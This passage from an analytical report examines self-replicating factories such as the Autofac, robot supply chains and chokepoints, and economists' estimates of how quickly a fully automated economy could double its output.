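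An Autofac would still need materials other than steel. Feynman estimates that its materials are 92% steel by weight and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The other 2% includes copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and all the electronics. Outsiders would still have to send what he calls a "starter pack", which he puts at about a kilogram per machine. A billion machines would therefore need about a million tonnes of starter packs.

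The one-kilogram figure matches the 2% but leaves out the lubricant. Lubricant adds 6% of 50 kilograms, or 3 kilograms per machine, which comes to 3 million tonnes for a billion machines. Feynman hopes the Autofacs could eventually make lubricant from carbon in the air.

The timing of pack deliveries is harder to manage than the total number. Because the population doubles every five weeks, half of all the packs have to arrive in the last five weeks, at about 100 million a week. If the suppliers could make only a million a week, the population could grow no faster than that, and reaching a billion would take about 19 years instead of three.

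### Objections to the Autofac

Readers raised many objections in the comments under Feynman's post, and he answered several of them.

One objection was that Feynman had underestimated the starter pack. The Autofac cannot make its own chips, circuit boards, camera lenses, camera sensors or motor controllers, and one reader thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in such inputs. Feynman replied that he too had been surprised by how small the non-steel share was. He had scaled it from the materials that the whole American economy uses, and he agreed that these parts are far more valuable per kilogram than steel. So the Autofac could reach 92% closure by mass, or 98% if it made its own lubricant, while parts from outside suppliers still made up most of its cost.

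Other readers asked about materials. Modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which wear out and are expensive to replace. Feynman answered that a shop can use hardened steel tools, as shops did in the past. When a tool gets blunt, the shop softens it with heat, sharpens it and hardens it again. Another reader pointed out that the steel for such tools contains uncommon metals, and that industry moved to carbide and plastics because they were cheaper. Feynman accepted some loss of efficiency if it made copying faster, so long as the machine's products were worth more than its inputs. He was unsure how many alloys the Autofac would need.

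A reader also wondered whether the copies would become less precise, since errors could build up if a slightly inaccurate machine made the tools for the next one. Feynman answered that toolmakers between 1750 and 1840 invented ways to make precise tools from less precise ones, and that the Autofac could apply them in each generation. The historical record supports the principle, though people did that work with great skill and patience.

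The most practical objection came from a reader whose former employer had spent more than ten years trying to automate its machining. Its robots often ran for six hours or more without help, but still needed people for jobs such as changing worn cutting edges and clearing away stringy tangles of metal. Another reader thought that AI models were too poor at long tasks to run the machine at all. This objection is the most likely to be out of date, because it was about the models of 2024.

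Feynman also mistakenly wrote that the power available from a windmill grows with the fifth power of its height. A reader calculated an exponent of roughly 2.4, because the area that the blades sweep grows with the square of the height and the wind is only a little stronger higher up. Doubling the height would then give about five times the power instead of 32 times, which weakens the case for one giant windmill shared by many Autofacs.

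Feynman said he expected a large project lasting many years. He also agreed that gradually replacing the workers in existing factories with humanoid robots might succeed first.

### The designs on the same measures

The table leaves out Moore's plants, which were a sketch.

| | NASA lunar factory | Desert auxons | Metzger's staged plan | Autofac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tonnes | About 20 kg per robot, in a colony the size of a football field | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 tonnes landed in all | 50 kg |
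| Raw materials | Lunar soil | Desert soil and air | Lunar soil and polar ice | Steel at first, later rock, water and air |
| Energy | 1.7 megawatts, solar | Its own solar panels | 64 kilowatts for the first set, mainly solar | 3 kilowatts, later from wind |
| Closure | 90 to 95% by mass, with 100% as a costlier option | Intended to be full, but not demonstrated | Rises to full by the sixth generation | 92% by mass once it has a steel mill |
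| Imported parts | Chips, ball bearings, precision instruments | None intended | Whole machines, then electronics, then chips | 1 kg starter pack, plus lubricant |
| Copying time | One working year, or two calendar years | 3 to 6 months | About two years per generation | Five weeks |
| People | Optional operators on Earth | Occasional reprogramming | Remote operators until the robots can work alone | Help when the AI gets stuck |

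The copying times range from five weeks to two years, and little in the designs constrains them. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass and found that it rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a system 10,000 times heavier would take about ten times as long. But Freitas had also designed a 443-tonne space probe that needs about 54 years to copy itself. The probe has just over four times the mass of the NASA factory but takes more than 50 times as long to copy itself.

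The energy estimates also differ. The NASA factory would use about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new machinery and the Autofac about 53, while the first machines in Metzger's plan would use 16 per kilogram of parts. The gap is partly because the Autofac starts with steel made elsewhere and the figure for Metzger's plan leaves out the heat that mirrors would collect from the sun. Even so, the figures for the NASA factory and Metzger's plan differ by a factor of nine, though both start from lunar soil. The designs are reasonable evidence that no step is physically impossible, but poor evidence of how fast a factory could copy itself.

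### Who can limit the copying

Feynman estimates that a billion Autofacs would amount to about a third of the world's industrial capacity. Their owner could not build another without a starter pack, so whoever makes the packs could limit copying, perhaps as a safety measure.

The power this gives depends on how many firms can make the contents. Many firms sell copper wire, clay and grinding wheels. The electronics are harder to source, although one reader of the post thought simple, older chips would be good enough, and those probably have more suppliers. The data centre may give its operator more power than the parts give their suppliers, because it houses the AI that runs every Autofac. The operator could stop all of them at once without withholding any parts.

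An owner could prepare for a dispute by stockpiling starter packs, since a million of them weigh only 1,000 tonnes and would fit on one small cargo ship. But the machines wear out. Feynman says only that each could make at least seven copies, which would take about eight months. If they lasted no longer than that, an owner who ran out of packs would soon have fewer and fewer machines.

Full closure would end the supplier's power over a factory's owner, and there is a strong reason to pursue it on the Moon. In Metzger's plan, if Earth kept supplying the chips, the mass launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry. Shipping a kilogram of chips on Earth costs very little, so a factory owner there would have much less reason to build a chip plant, unless the supplier charged too much or refused to sell. Dependence on suppliers could therefore last longer on Earth than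 on the Moon.

Other controls, such as the radio signal that Lackner and Wendt suggested for shutting down the auxons' solar panels, could still work under full closure, but only if the builders included them and somebody other than the owner could use them. Metzger and colleagues also see a national security risk, warning that the first nation to control a self-expanding industry in space would permanently lead any nation that started later in industrial power.

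## How far working factories make their own machines

Robots have helped to make other robots since January 1981, when Fujitsu Fanuc opened a plant in Japan. The plant cost $38 million and ran unstaffed for one or two of its three daily shifts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the company expected about 100 people to supervise $70 million of production in the first year. Within five years it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, partly by putting some of its own robots to work. An ordinary machine factory with that output would have needed more than ten times as many workers.

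Those were forecasts, and the plant did so poorly as a business that Fanuc eventually closed it. The company tried again in 1998 with a new plant, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a 3D vision sensor to find the parts and six force sensors to correct errors in their position. Freitas and Merkle call these robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts", which puts them in Phase A on the NASA study's scale.

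Making parts has been easier to leave unattended than assembling them. Around 2000, the machine shop at Haas Automation, a Californian machine-tool maker, ran its second shift almost without people, while assembly ran only one shift a day. At a smaller firm in Leicester, an operator set up the machines at 6 pm and checked them at 9, and they then cut metal unattended until 7 the next morning.

As of 2004, people still had to supervise production, maintain the equipment, trace faults and do the more complicated assembly. Robots could place components on circuit boards, but workers mostly installed wiring, optics and sensors by hand, and a modern robot needs all three. Engineers also had to design and debug each automated line for a particular product. If a factory had improved its own robots, engineers would therefore have had to change the line.

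A factory can also come close to copying itself with little automation. The company Science Network marketed small factories in shipping containers, such as bakeries and tyre-retreading shops, to developing countries. It also designed a $3.2 million assembly plant to make more than 700 kinds of these factories, including ones for machine tools, ball bearings and electrical generators. The whole system relied on human operators. Freitas and Merkle thought the range of factories might be wide enough to equip a second assembly plant, but they found nothing in print that settled the question.

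### Industrial robots in use

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock grew by 9% that year, fast enough to double in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, nearly a third of which replaced old ones. China installed 354,000, or 59% of the total. The federation, the industry's own association, expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady growth but far short of an industrial explosion.

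Industrial robots are fairly cheap. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of a year's installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each.

Nobody in the robot industry seems to publish a count of robots that make robots. The closest substitute is the number installed by makers of metal goods and machinery. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that these firms installed 78,700 robots in China in 2025, up 44% from the year before. They accounted for more than a fifth of the Chinese total, and their installations grew much faster than those in the country as a whole. But the category includes products from steel parts to pumps, so only some of those robots make machines, and fewer still make robots.

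### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots matter here because they might do jobs that fixed arms cannot, in factories laid out for people. Estimates of their number differ widely. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, including only professional-use robots taller than 140 centimetres, according to its press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000. The industry analyst Wang puts production at more than 20,000, with only about a tenth in real-world use.

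The sources agree more on how the robots were used. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* quotes the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that many went to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models. Carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant. The federation adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

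Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but they distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and few buyers want the robots for useful work. The accounts of Unitree, the Chinese firm that claims to ship the most humanoids, partly support their caution. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), but grew by only 49% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19*. Falling prices may explain part of the slowdown.

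Unitree's filings also give a rough idea of what a humanoid costs to make. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* reports that the firm shipped just over 5,500 in 2025 and earned 868 million yuan from them, an average of about 158,000 yuan ($23,000) each. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report of the firm's presentation to investors, gives a gross margin of 63% on humanoids. Making one therefore cost something like $8,500, before research and other overheads. The cheapest models sell for much less than the average. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for the child-sized G1.

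Tesla has published no comparable figures for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company began production on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026 but disclosed neither a price nor the number made. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Tesla's earlier targets are a reason to discount this one. It had planned to make 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. But by July 2026 it had not publicly shown any production unit from the new line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

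### How much of the work robots do

Claims about using robots to make robots are mostly announcements. Tesla says it will eventually use Optimus in its own factories, but the first robots are going to a programme that collects training data. The robot maker Leju has a line in Foshan, China, with 24 assembly stages that is supposed to finish a humanoid every 30 minutes, according to *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the newsletter Evidence Engineering. The line would make about 17,500 a year if it ran without a break, more than Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world in 2025. No independent check of that rate has turned up, and a fast line may still have a person working at every stage.

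CATL, the Chinese battery maker, makes a narrower claim. Its robot fits connectors on a production line with more than 99% accuracy and has completely replaced manual labour at that step, according to Kommersant's *IFR*. This is useful work on a part that robots need, but the figure has not been independently confirmed either. Even 99% accuracy may be too low for a long series of such steps. If a product needed 100 connections and each had a 99% chance of being right, only about 37% of products would have no faults, and somebody would have to find and fix the rest.

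Final assembly is also a smaller part of the problem than these announcements suggest. Denain and Rivière use battery and car plants to estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. Agility Robotics, an American firm, plans 500 staff for a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, or 100 hours per robot at the same working hours. The firm currently makes 150 to 500 a year.

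At $30 an hour, 8 to 24 hours of labour would cost $240 to $720, and Agility's 100 hours would cost $3,000. If robots did all of this labour, their owner would save some money, but the factory would still have to buy its motors, gears and chips. So a plant where robots assemble robots can have high closure in assembly but low closure by value.

### Following the parts of a humanoid

Most parts of a humanoid robot are ordinary components that are already mass-produced. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. According to Denain and Rivière, even a tenfold increase in robot production would barely affect these industries. The anonymous blog Robots in Life objects that battery makers would need years to retool for the smaller packs that humanoids use. Retooling could delay robot production, but it would not cause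 a shortage of cells or materials.

The scarcer parts are in the joints. An actuator, the unit that moves a joint, usually combines a motor with a reducer, a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière took the world's yearly output of each part and divided it by the number in one robot:

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
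|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Gears for joints that bear heavy loads, such as the hip | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducer | Gears often used in the elbow | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducer | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensor | Measures twisting force | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoder | Measures the angle of a joint | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong straight push | 1,500,000 |
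| Motion controller | Coordinates the motors | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motor | Moves to a commanded position | 4,545,000 |

A robot needs every part on the list, so the scarcest part, reducers, limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the output of 2025. The true limit is lower because makers of industrial arms and other machines buy the same parts. It would fall further if robots had more dexterous hands. Tesla's design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands like these could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. However, their figures for the scarcer parts may be too low, since there is little public data on production.

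Japanese firms such as Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco have long led in precision reducers, but Chinese manufacturers are now undercutting them. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, which is hard to achieve but does not require the clean rooms of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A supplier that refused to sell would give its rivals a reason to expand, so reducers are a weak long-term chokepoint.

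The whole supply chain for mechanical parts is increasingly Chinese. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* says that many of the important parts resemble those of electric cars, which gives China a head start. Unitree designs its own core components. Tesla also buys some of its parts in China. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* names three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as approved suppliers for Optimus. Musk has complained that Optimus has no existing supply chain, so Tesla presumably could not switch to other suppliers quickly.

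### Magnets, chips and the machines that make chips

The strongest compact motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals such as neodymium. China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths, according to the Robots in Life blog. Its share of refining and magnet-making is higher, with common estimates for magnets around 90%. Ore is available elsewhere, so other countries depend on China mainly for processing, and they could build their own plants in time. Motors without rare earths also exist, but they are usually heavier for the same force, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a fixed machine. Gree and Midea of China and LG of South Korea hold many of the patents for these motors, according to Evidence Engineering.

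Chips depend on fewer firms. Dozens of companies make the simple ones that run motors and sensors. Most of the world relies on TSMC in Taiwan for the most advanced processors, which train AI models and can run them inside a robot. TSMC and its few competitors print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The mirrors in these machines come from Zeiss in Germany. Chinese firms cannot buy the machines because of export controls, though they can make less advanced processors with older equipment.

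No country has full closure in the most advanced robots, even with people doing all the work. China comes close in the mechanical parts but lacks the best lithography machines. The United States designs leading processors but imports many of the parts for robot joints. Some companies are trying to bring more of their supply chains in-house. Tesla is building a chip plant in Austin and plans to start commissioning its equipment in 2027. If the plant succeeds, Tesla will depend less on TSMC and other chipmakers but will still need the companies that make and service the plant's machines.

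Binder estimates that robots and computer chips would be only a small fraction of an automated economy's output. Even if chips did little to slow the economy's growth, whoever supplied the lithography machines could still have a lot of power over the owners of robot factories.

### How fast the gaps could close

People run every factory behind these figures, so the data cannot show how fast closure would rise if AI could do skilled manual work. Denain and Rivière offer a baseline without that change, in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and ordinary engineers and workers are still in charge. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries, though American firms can refit a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Allowing for these construction times and the supply of reducers, they think the world could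 clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible.

Denain and Rivière compared this with past emergencies. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite huge government spending. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to shorten the timelines only after the first few waves of production.

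Binder is more optimistic about what skilled control would change. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. People have also used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material, build undersea structures and perform surgery. In his view, these machines lacked only a cheap, competent operator, and AI could become one.

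This is good evidence that existing hardware can do much skilled work, but not that it can do all of it cheaply. Most of Binder's examples are jobs where the customer would pay a high price because a person could not be there. Tesla's engineers still find hands the hardest part of Optimus to design, and Musk has said the robot's reliability needs more work. A robot that often breaks down adds to the maintenance people now do. But simple grippers may be enough for many factory jobs. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has used them for high-precision tasks.

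Skilled AI control would probably help soonest with the jobs that Freitas and Merkle found people still doing in 2004, such as routing wires, fitting sensors and repairing machines. It would help less at first with lithography, which depends on specialised knowledge and equipment developed over decades and isn't held back by a shortage of labour. AI might eventually help with that too, but no measurements from current factories show how long it would take.

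The closest available measurement is of how far a country has replaced foreign suppliers of its robots. Chinese firms supplied 30% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2020 and 57% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. The share slipped to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster. The rise to 57% was rapid, and people achieved it without advanced AI. But the share is based on whole robots, and a Chinese robot may still contain Japanese gears.

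## How fast an automated economy could double

If machines could do every job in mines, power stations and factories, the stock of machines could probably double every one to two years. Several calculations give roughly this figure. They all assume full automation, with robots that work at least as well as people, and none estimates whether or when AI will reach that point. For comparison, an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

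### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar, in the Forethought note, divide an industrial explosion into three stages. They think physical output could rise about tenfold in the first stage, when AI directs human workers. They reach this estimate by multiplying three gains. Individual workers could become about twice as productive, firms could organise production about three times better, and people who lose office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers.

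Tenfold looks high. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, but good workers are one reason for that, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and floor space.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and growth depends on how fast robots and factories can make more of themselves. Most of the calculations describe this stage. The third stage is nanotechnology, where Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could fall to days or weeks, based on how fast small animals breed.

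Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up. Costs usually fall as an industry produces more, and if robots become half as expensive to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double in other industries before costs halved. It took about three doublings for the American economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. The only figure they found for robots was one doubling, from an investment firm that gave no raw data. Their overall guess is between one and five doublings.

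Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so the pattern has to break down at some point. Past cost reductions also came from industries in which engineers had years to learn between doublings, so they may be a poor guide to an economy that doubles in weeks.

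### How soon a robot pays for itself

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare the value of a robot's work with the cost of making it. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot produces three times as much as this worker because it works day and night, and that this output doubles because AI directs the robot as well as the best human workers. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months, and an owner who spends all the earnings on more robots doubles their number in that time.

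They then lengthen this estimate, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. The manufacturer might spread the factory's cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves within a year, so this charge is ten times higher.

The effect depends on how much of the price is for the factory. If the factory accounts for $20,000 of the $100,000 (an invented share), the doubling time T, in years, has to satisfy

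240,000 × T = 80,000 + 20,000 × 10/T

which gives about 1.1 years. Speed also costs money. Factories now take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require new ones within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then bring it back to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Elsewhere in the same appendix they settle on "a few years", so the estimate is loose even by their own account.

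Binder does a similar calculation with a wage of $30 an hour and a robot that costs $30,000, and gets a payback time of six weeks. Most of the difference comes from the cheaper robot. Both calculations use today's wages, which would fall if hundreds of millions of robots competed for the same work. A short payback time shows that the first capable robots would be an excellent investment, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow.

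### Output compared with capital

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a comparison between what factories produce and what the factories are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a second factory in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints billions, but the industry is about a thousand times larger than that. The ratio is the same either way.)

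Dividing capital by output leaves out compounding, since the first new factories would start to produce before the two years were up. If every dollar of value immediately became working capital, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in about 17 months. But some output has to replace worn-out equipment. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would be about 21 months, so two years is a reasonable starting point.

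Davidson and Hadshar make three adjustments. Wages account for very roughly half the cost of production, and robots would also cost money, so less than the full $2.6 trillion would be available to reinvest. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also think that very capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less. The adjustment for AI management has the least evidence, and without it the estimate is closer to two years.

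To expand, factories need ore, electricity and builders as well as manufactured goods. The mines, power stations and building firms that provide these need equipment of their own, which the manufacturing figures leave out.

### Counting every industry

Binder's input-output calculation includes it. The idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one good. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of the good as an input and needs *k* dollars of capital, and that a fraction *d* of the capital wears out each year. After the economy has replaced its inputs and worn-out capital, it has 1 − *a* − *dk* dollars left. Each extra dollar of yearly output needs *k* dollars of new capital, so the growth rate is

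*g* = (1 − *a* − *dk*) / *k*

If *a* is 0.4, *k* is 1 and *d* is 0.1, the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years (0.69 divided by the growth rate). An economy grows faster if it uses fewer inputs, ties up less capital or its equipment lasts longer.

Now suppose there are two industries, machinery and steel, and nothing wears out. Making $1 of machinery a year uses up 40 cents of steel and requires $1 of machines. Making $1 of steel a year requires $2 of machines and no other inputs. An economy that makes $1 of machinery a year must also make 40 cents of steel, which requires another 80 cents of machines, so it needs $1.80 of machines in total. It adds $1 of machines a year to that $1.80, so it grows by about 56% a year. The calculation also gives the best mix of industries, since extra steel would pile up unused and too little would leave the machinery factories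 short.

Real economies have hundreds of industries, so Binder replaces the single numbers with tables. Let *x* be the list of what each industry produces. Table *A* records the inputs that each industry uses up, table *K* the capital it needs, and table *D* the replacements for worn-out capital. If the economy reinvests everything and every industry grows at the same rate, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

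In words, output equals inputs plus replacements plus new capital. Moving inputs and replacements to the left gives (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*, where *I* is the identity table, which leaves a list unchanged. Solving this eigenvalue problem means finding a mix of industries that can grow without changing its proportions. If the industries depend on one another, only one such mix has positive output in every industry, and its growth rate is the fastest that the production methods can sustain.

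This is the Von Neumann growth rate, which Von Neumann proved exists for any economy in which goods make more goods and all the surplus goes back into production. The numbers come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That supports using the tables for ordinary growth over five years, but nobody has tested them on an economy that doubles every year.

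Binder uses American tables for 2017 and assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, production methods stay the same, and there is no foreign trade or new technology. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people working ordinary hours. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces more than a hundred people. The number of people a server replaces depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

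The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds one cost at a time. The table shows the resulting doubling times in years, with each row including the costs in the rows above it:

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock, with stops for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
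| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder's main estimates of the doubling time are 1.2 years and 9 months, the two right-hand figures in the row for construction delays. He expects a robot economy to double in a time between these two if it reinvests everything. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

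In an economy growing this fast, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today, and construction almost 20%, compared with under 5%. Robot manufacturing takes only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. By Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, with factories running around the clock and before any allowance for fuel or delays. That is a larger effect than he suggests in his later article, where he says that even such an increase would not affect growth much.

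### Chips and construction

Chips could be hard to supply even though they take a small share of output. Input-output tables record average spending by whole industries, so they don't distinguish one of ASML's lithography machines from other machinery of the same value. The calculation estimates how fast an economy could grow once it had enough of everything, and leaves out how long ASML and its suppliers would take to increase their output tenfold. A shortage of lithography machines would mainly delay the start of rapid growth, but it could also lower the long-run rate if lithography always took longer to double than other industries. In the third part of the series, Binder allows extra time for chip plants to start working properly after construction, though this is still an average for the industry.

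Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a simple model. If capital would grow at a rate *r* without delays, and new capital takes *L* years to start working, the growth rate is

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

where e is about 2.718. With *r* at 0.8 and no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. With a two-year delay on everything, *g* falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. Doubling *r* to 1.6 would then raise *g* only to 0.54. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more of that growth it loses to delays.

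A new machine in an existing factory can start work within weeks, so only some new production has to wait for buildings. Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of around 17 months even with a two-year wait for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, if factories run around the clock. His main estimates use six months for buildings and one month for equipment. These are average waits, and because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction.

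Binder's delays seem fair for a robot workforce. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, although most factories take one or two years. The delays cover transport, building and installation, so planning disputes and slow permits would add to them.

### Ore and fuel

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ore. Binder estimates that, over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would come to need two to three times as much capital per tonne of metal, and mines for iron and most other ores about 1.5 times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77, because mining is a small part of the economy and most of the metal the economy uses is steel.

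Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that leaves less than two and a half years of growth. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so the economy would have to replace its energy system during its first few doublings.

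This makes Binder's main estimates look optimistic. He allows for poorer ore and cleaner energy by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, which gives a growth rate of 0.70 with factories running around the clock. But when he models a fully electric economy directly, the rate is 0.45 with solar power and batteries (a doubling time of 18 months) and 0.50 with nuclear power (17 months), before any construction delays. If delays slowed the solar economy by the same proportion as in his main estimate, it would double in about 1.8 years. He also assumes batteries that store only four hours of power, which would not last the night. In the later article, Binder says an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

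The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains how energy limits the speed of economic growth. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day, its payback time would be ten days, and no economy that ran on such panels could grow faster than they paid back their energy. Present-day panels have a payback time of about a year.

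### Consumption and saving

All the rates so far assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production needs. Binder estimates the effect of consumption with a standard formula from growth theory, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*) / *θ*

Here *r* is the growth rate if everything is reinvested, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, and *θ* is how strongly they prefer a steady standard of living to a low one now and a high one later. The results in his table match a *ρ* of about 10% a year and a *θ* of about 1.5. These values lengthen his main estimates of the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2 years, and from 9 months to 1.2 years.

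Binder also says that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out costlier fuel and construction delays, since an economy that doubles every 1.2 years would take more than two years to double if it halved its reinvestment. Competition between firms or countries could push reinvestment higher, but Binder's formula describes a single planner with no rivals.

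Growth models give much the same result using far fewer numbers. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson published a model in which machines at first make human work more valuable and later replace it. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists his estimate among those that put the doubling time at about a year under full automation. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed many growth models. According to the press article *Eureka all day long*, they found that an economy with fully automated production and unchanging technology would settle at a constant growth rate, which would depend on how much of its output it saved and reinvested.

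This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the models share a basic structure in which capital makes more capital. Their growth rates therefore depend largely on how much a dollar of capital produces. The review also clarifies that economists usually reserve the word "explosion" for growth that keeps getting faster. Automating production with fixed technology gives fast but steady growth, and the growth rate rises only if technology also improves.

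### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy could not start doubling every year as soon as AI was ready. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any capable robots. It also consumes about four-fifths of its output, according to Binder, and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

Suppose a new automated sector grows at a rate of 0.6 a year by reinvesting everything, needs $1.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and also receives 10% of the old economy's output as investment. Its output would match the old economy's after 3.8 years, doubling the total. If it received only 1%, this would take 7.5 years. Cutting the old economy's investment tenfold adds less than four years because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

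Binder models the transition in more detail, with 71 industries and consumption at or above today's level. He uses electricity to measure the size of the economy, since every industry needs it. In his model, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. With plausible assumptions about saving and construction, the first doubling takes four to five years. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts small. Electricity takes longer because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of capital.

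Binder expects that investors would at first outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive and factories might hire more people. The number of robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

These figures come from a model in which a single planner knows every industry's needs in advance and always makes the best investment. Real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others, but they might also start building before full automation, which would shorten the wait. The four to five years are counted from when robots can do all the work, not from today.

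### Changing the production methods

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the economy choose its production methods again. American factories use methods that suit high wages and low interest rates. In a robot economy labour would cost about 8% of today's wage, while capital would be precious because it could double so quickly. Binder considers four changes:

- Firms stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems.
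- Ordinary factories adopt some of the practices of the best ones. Within a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close a third of the gap.
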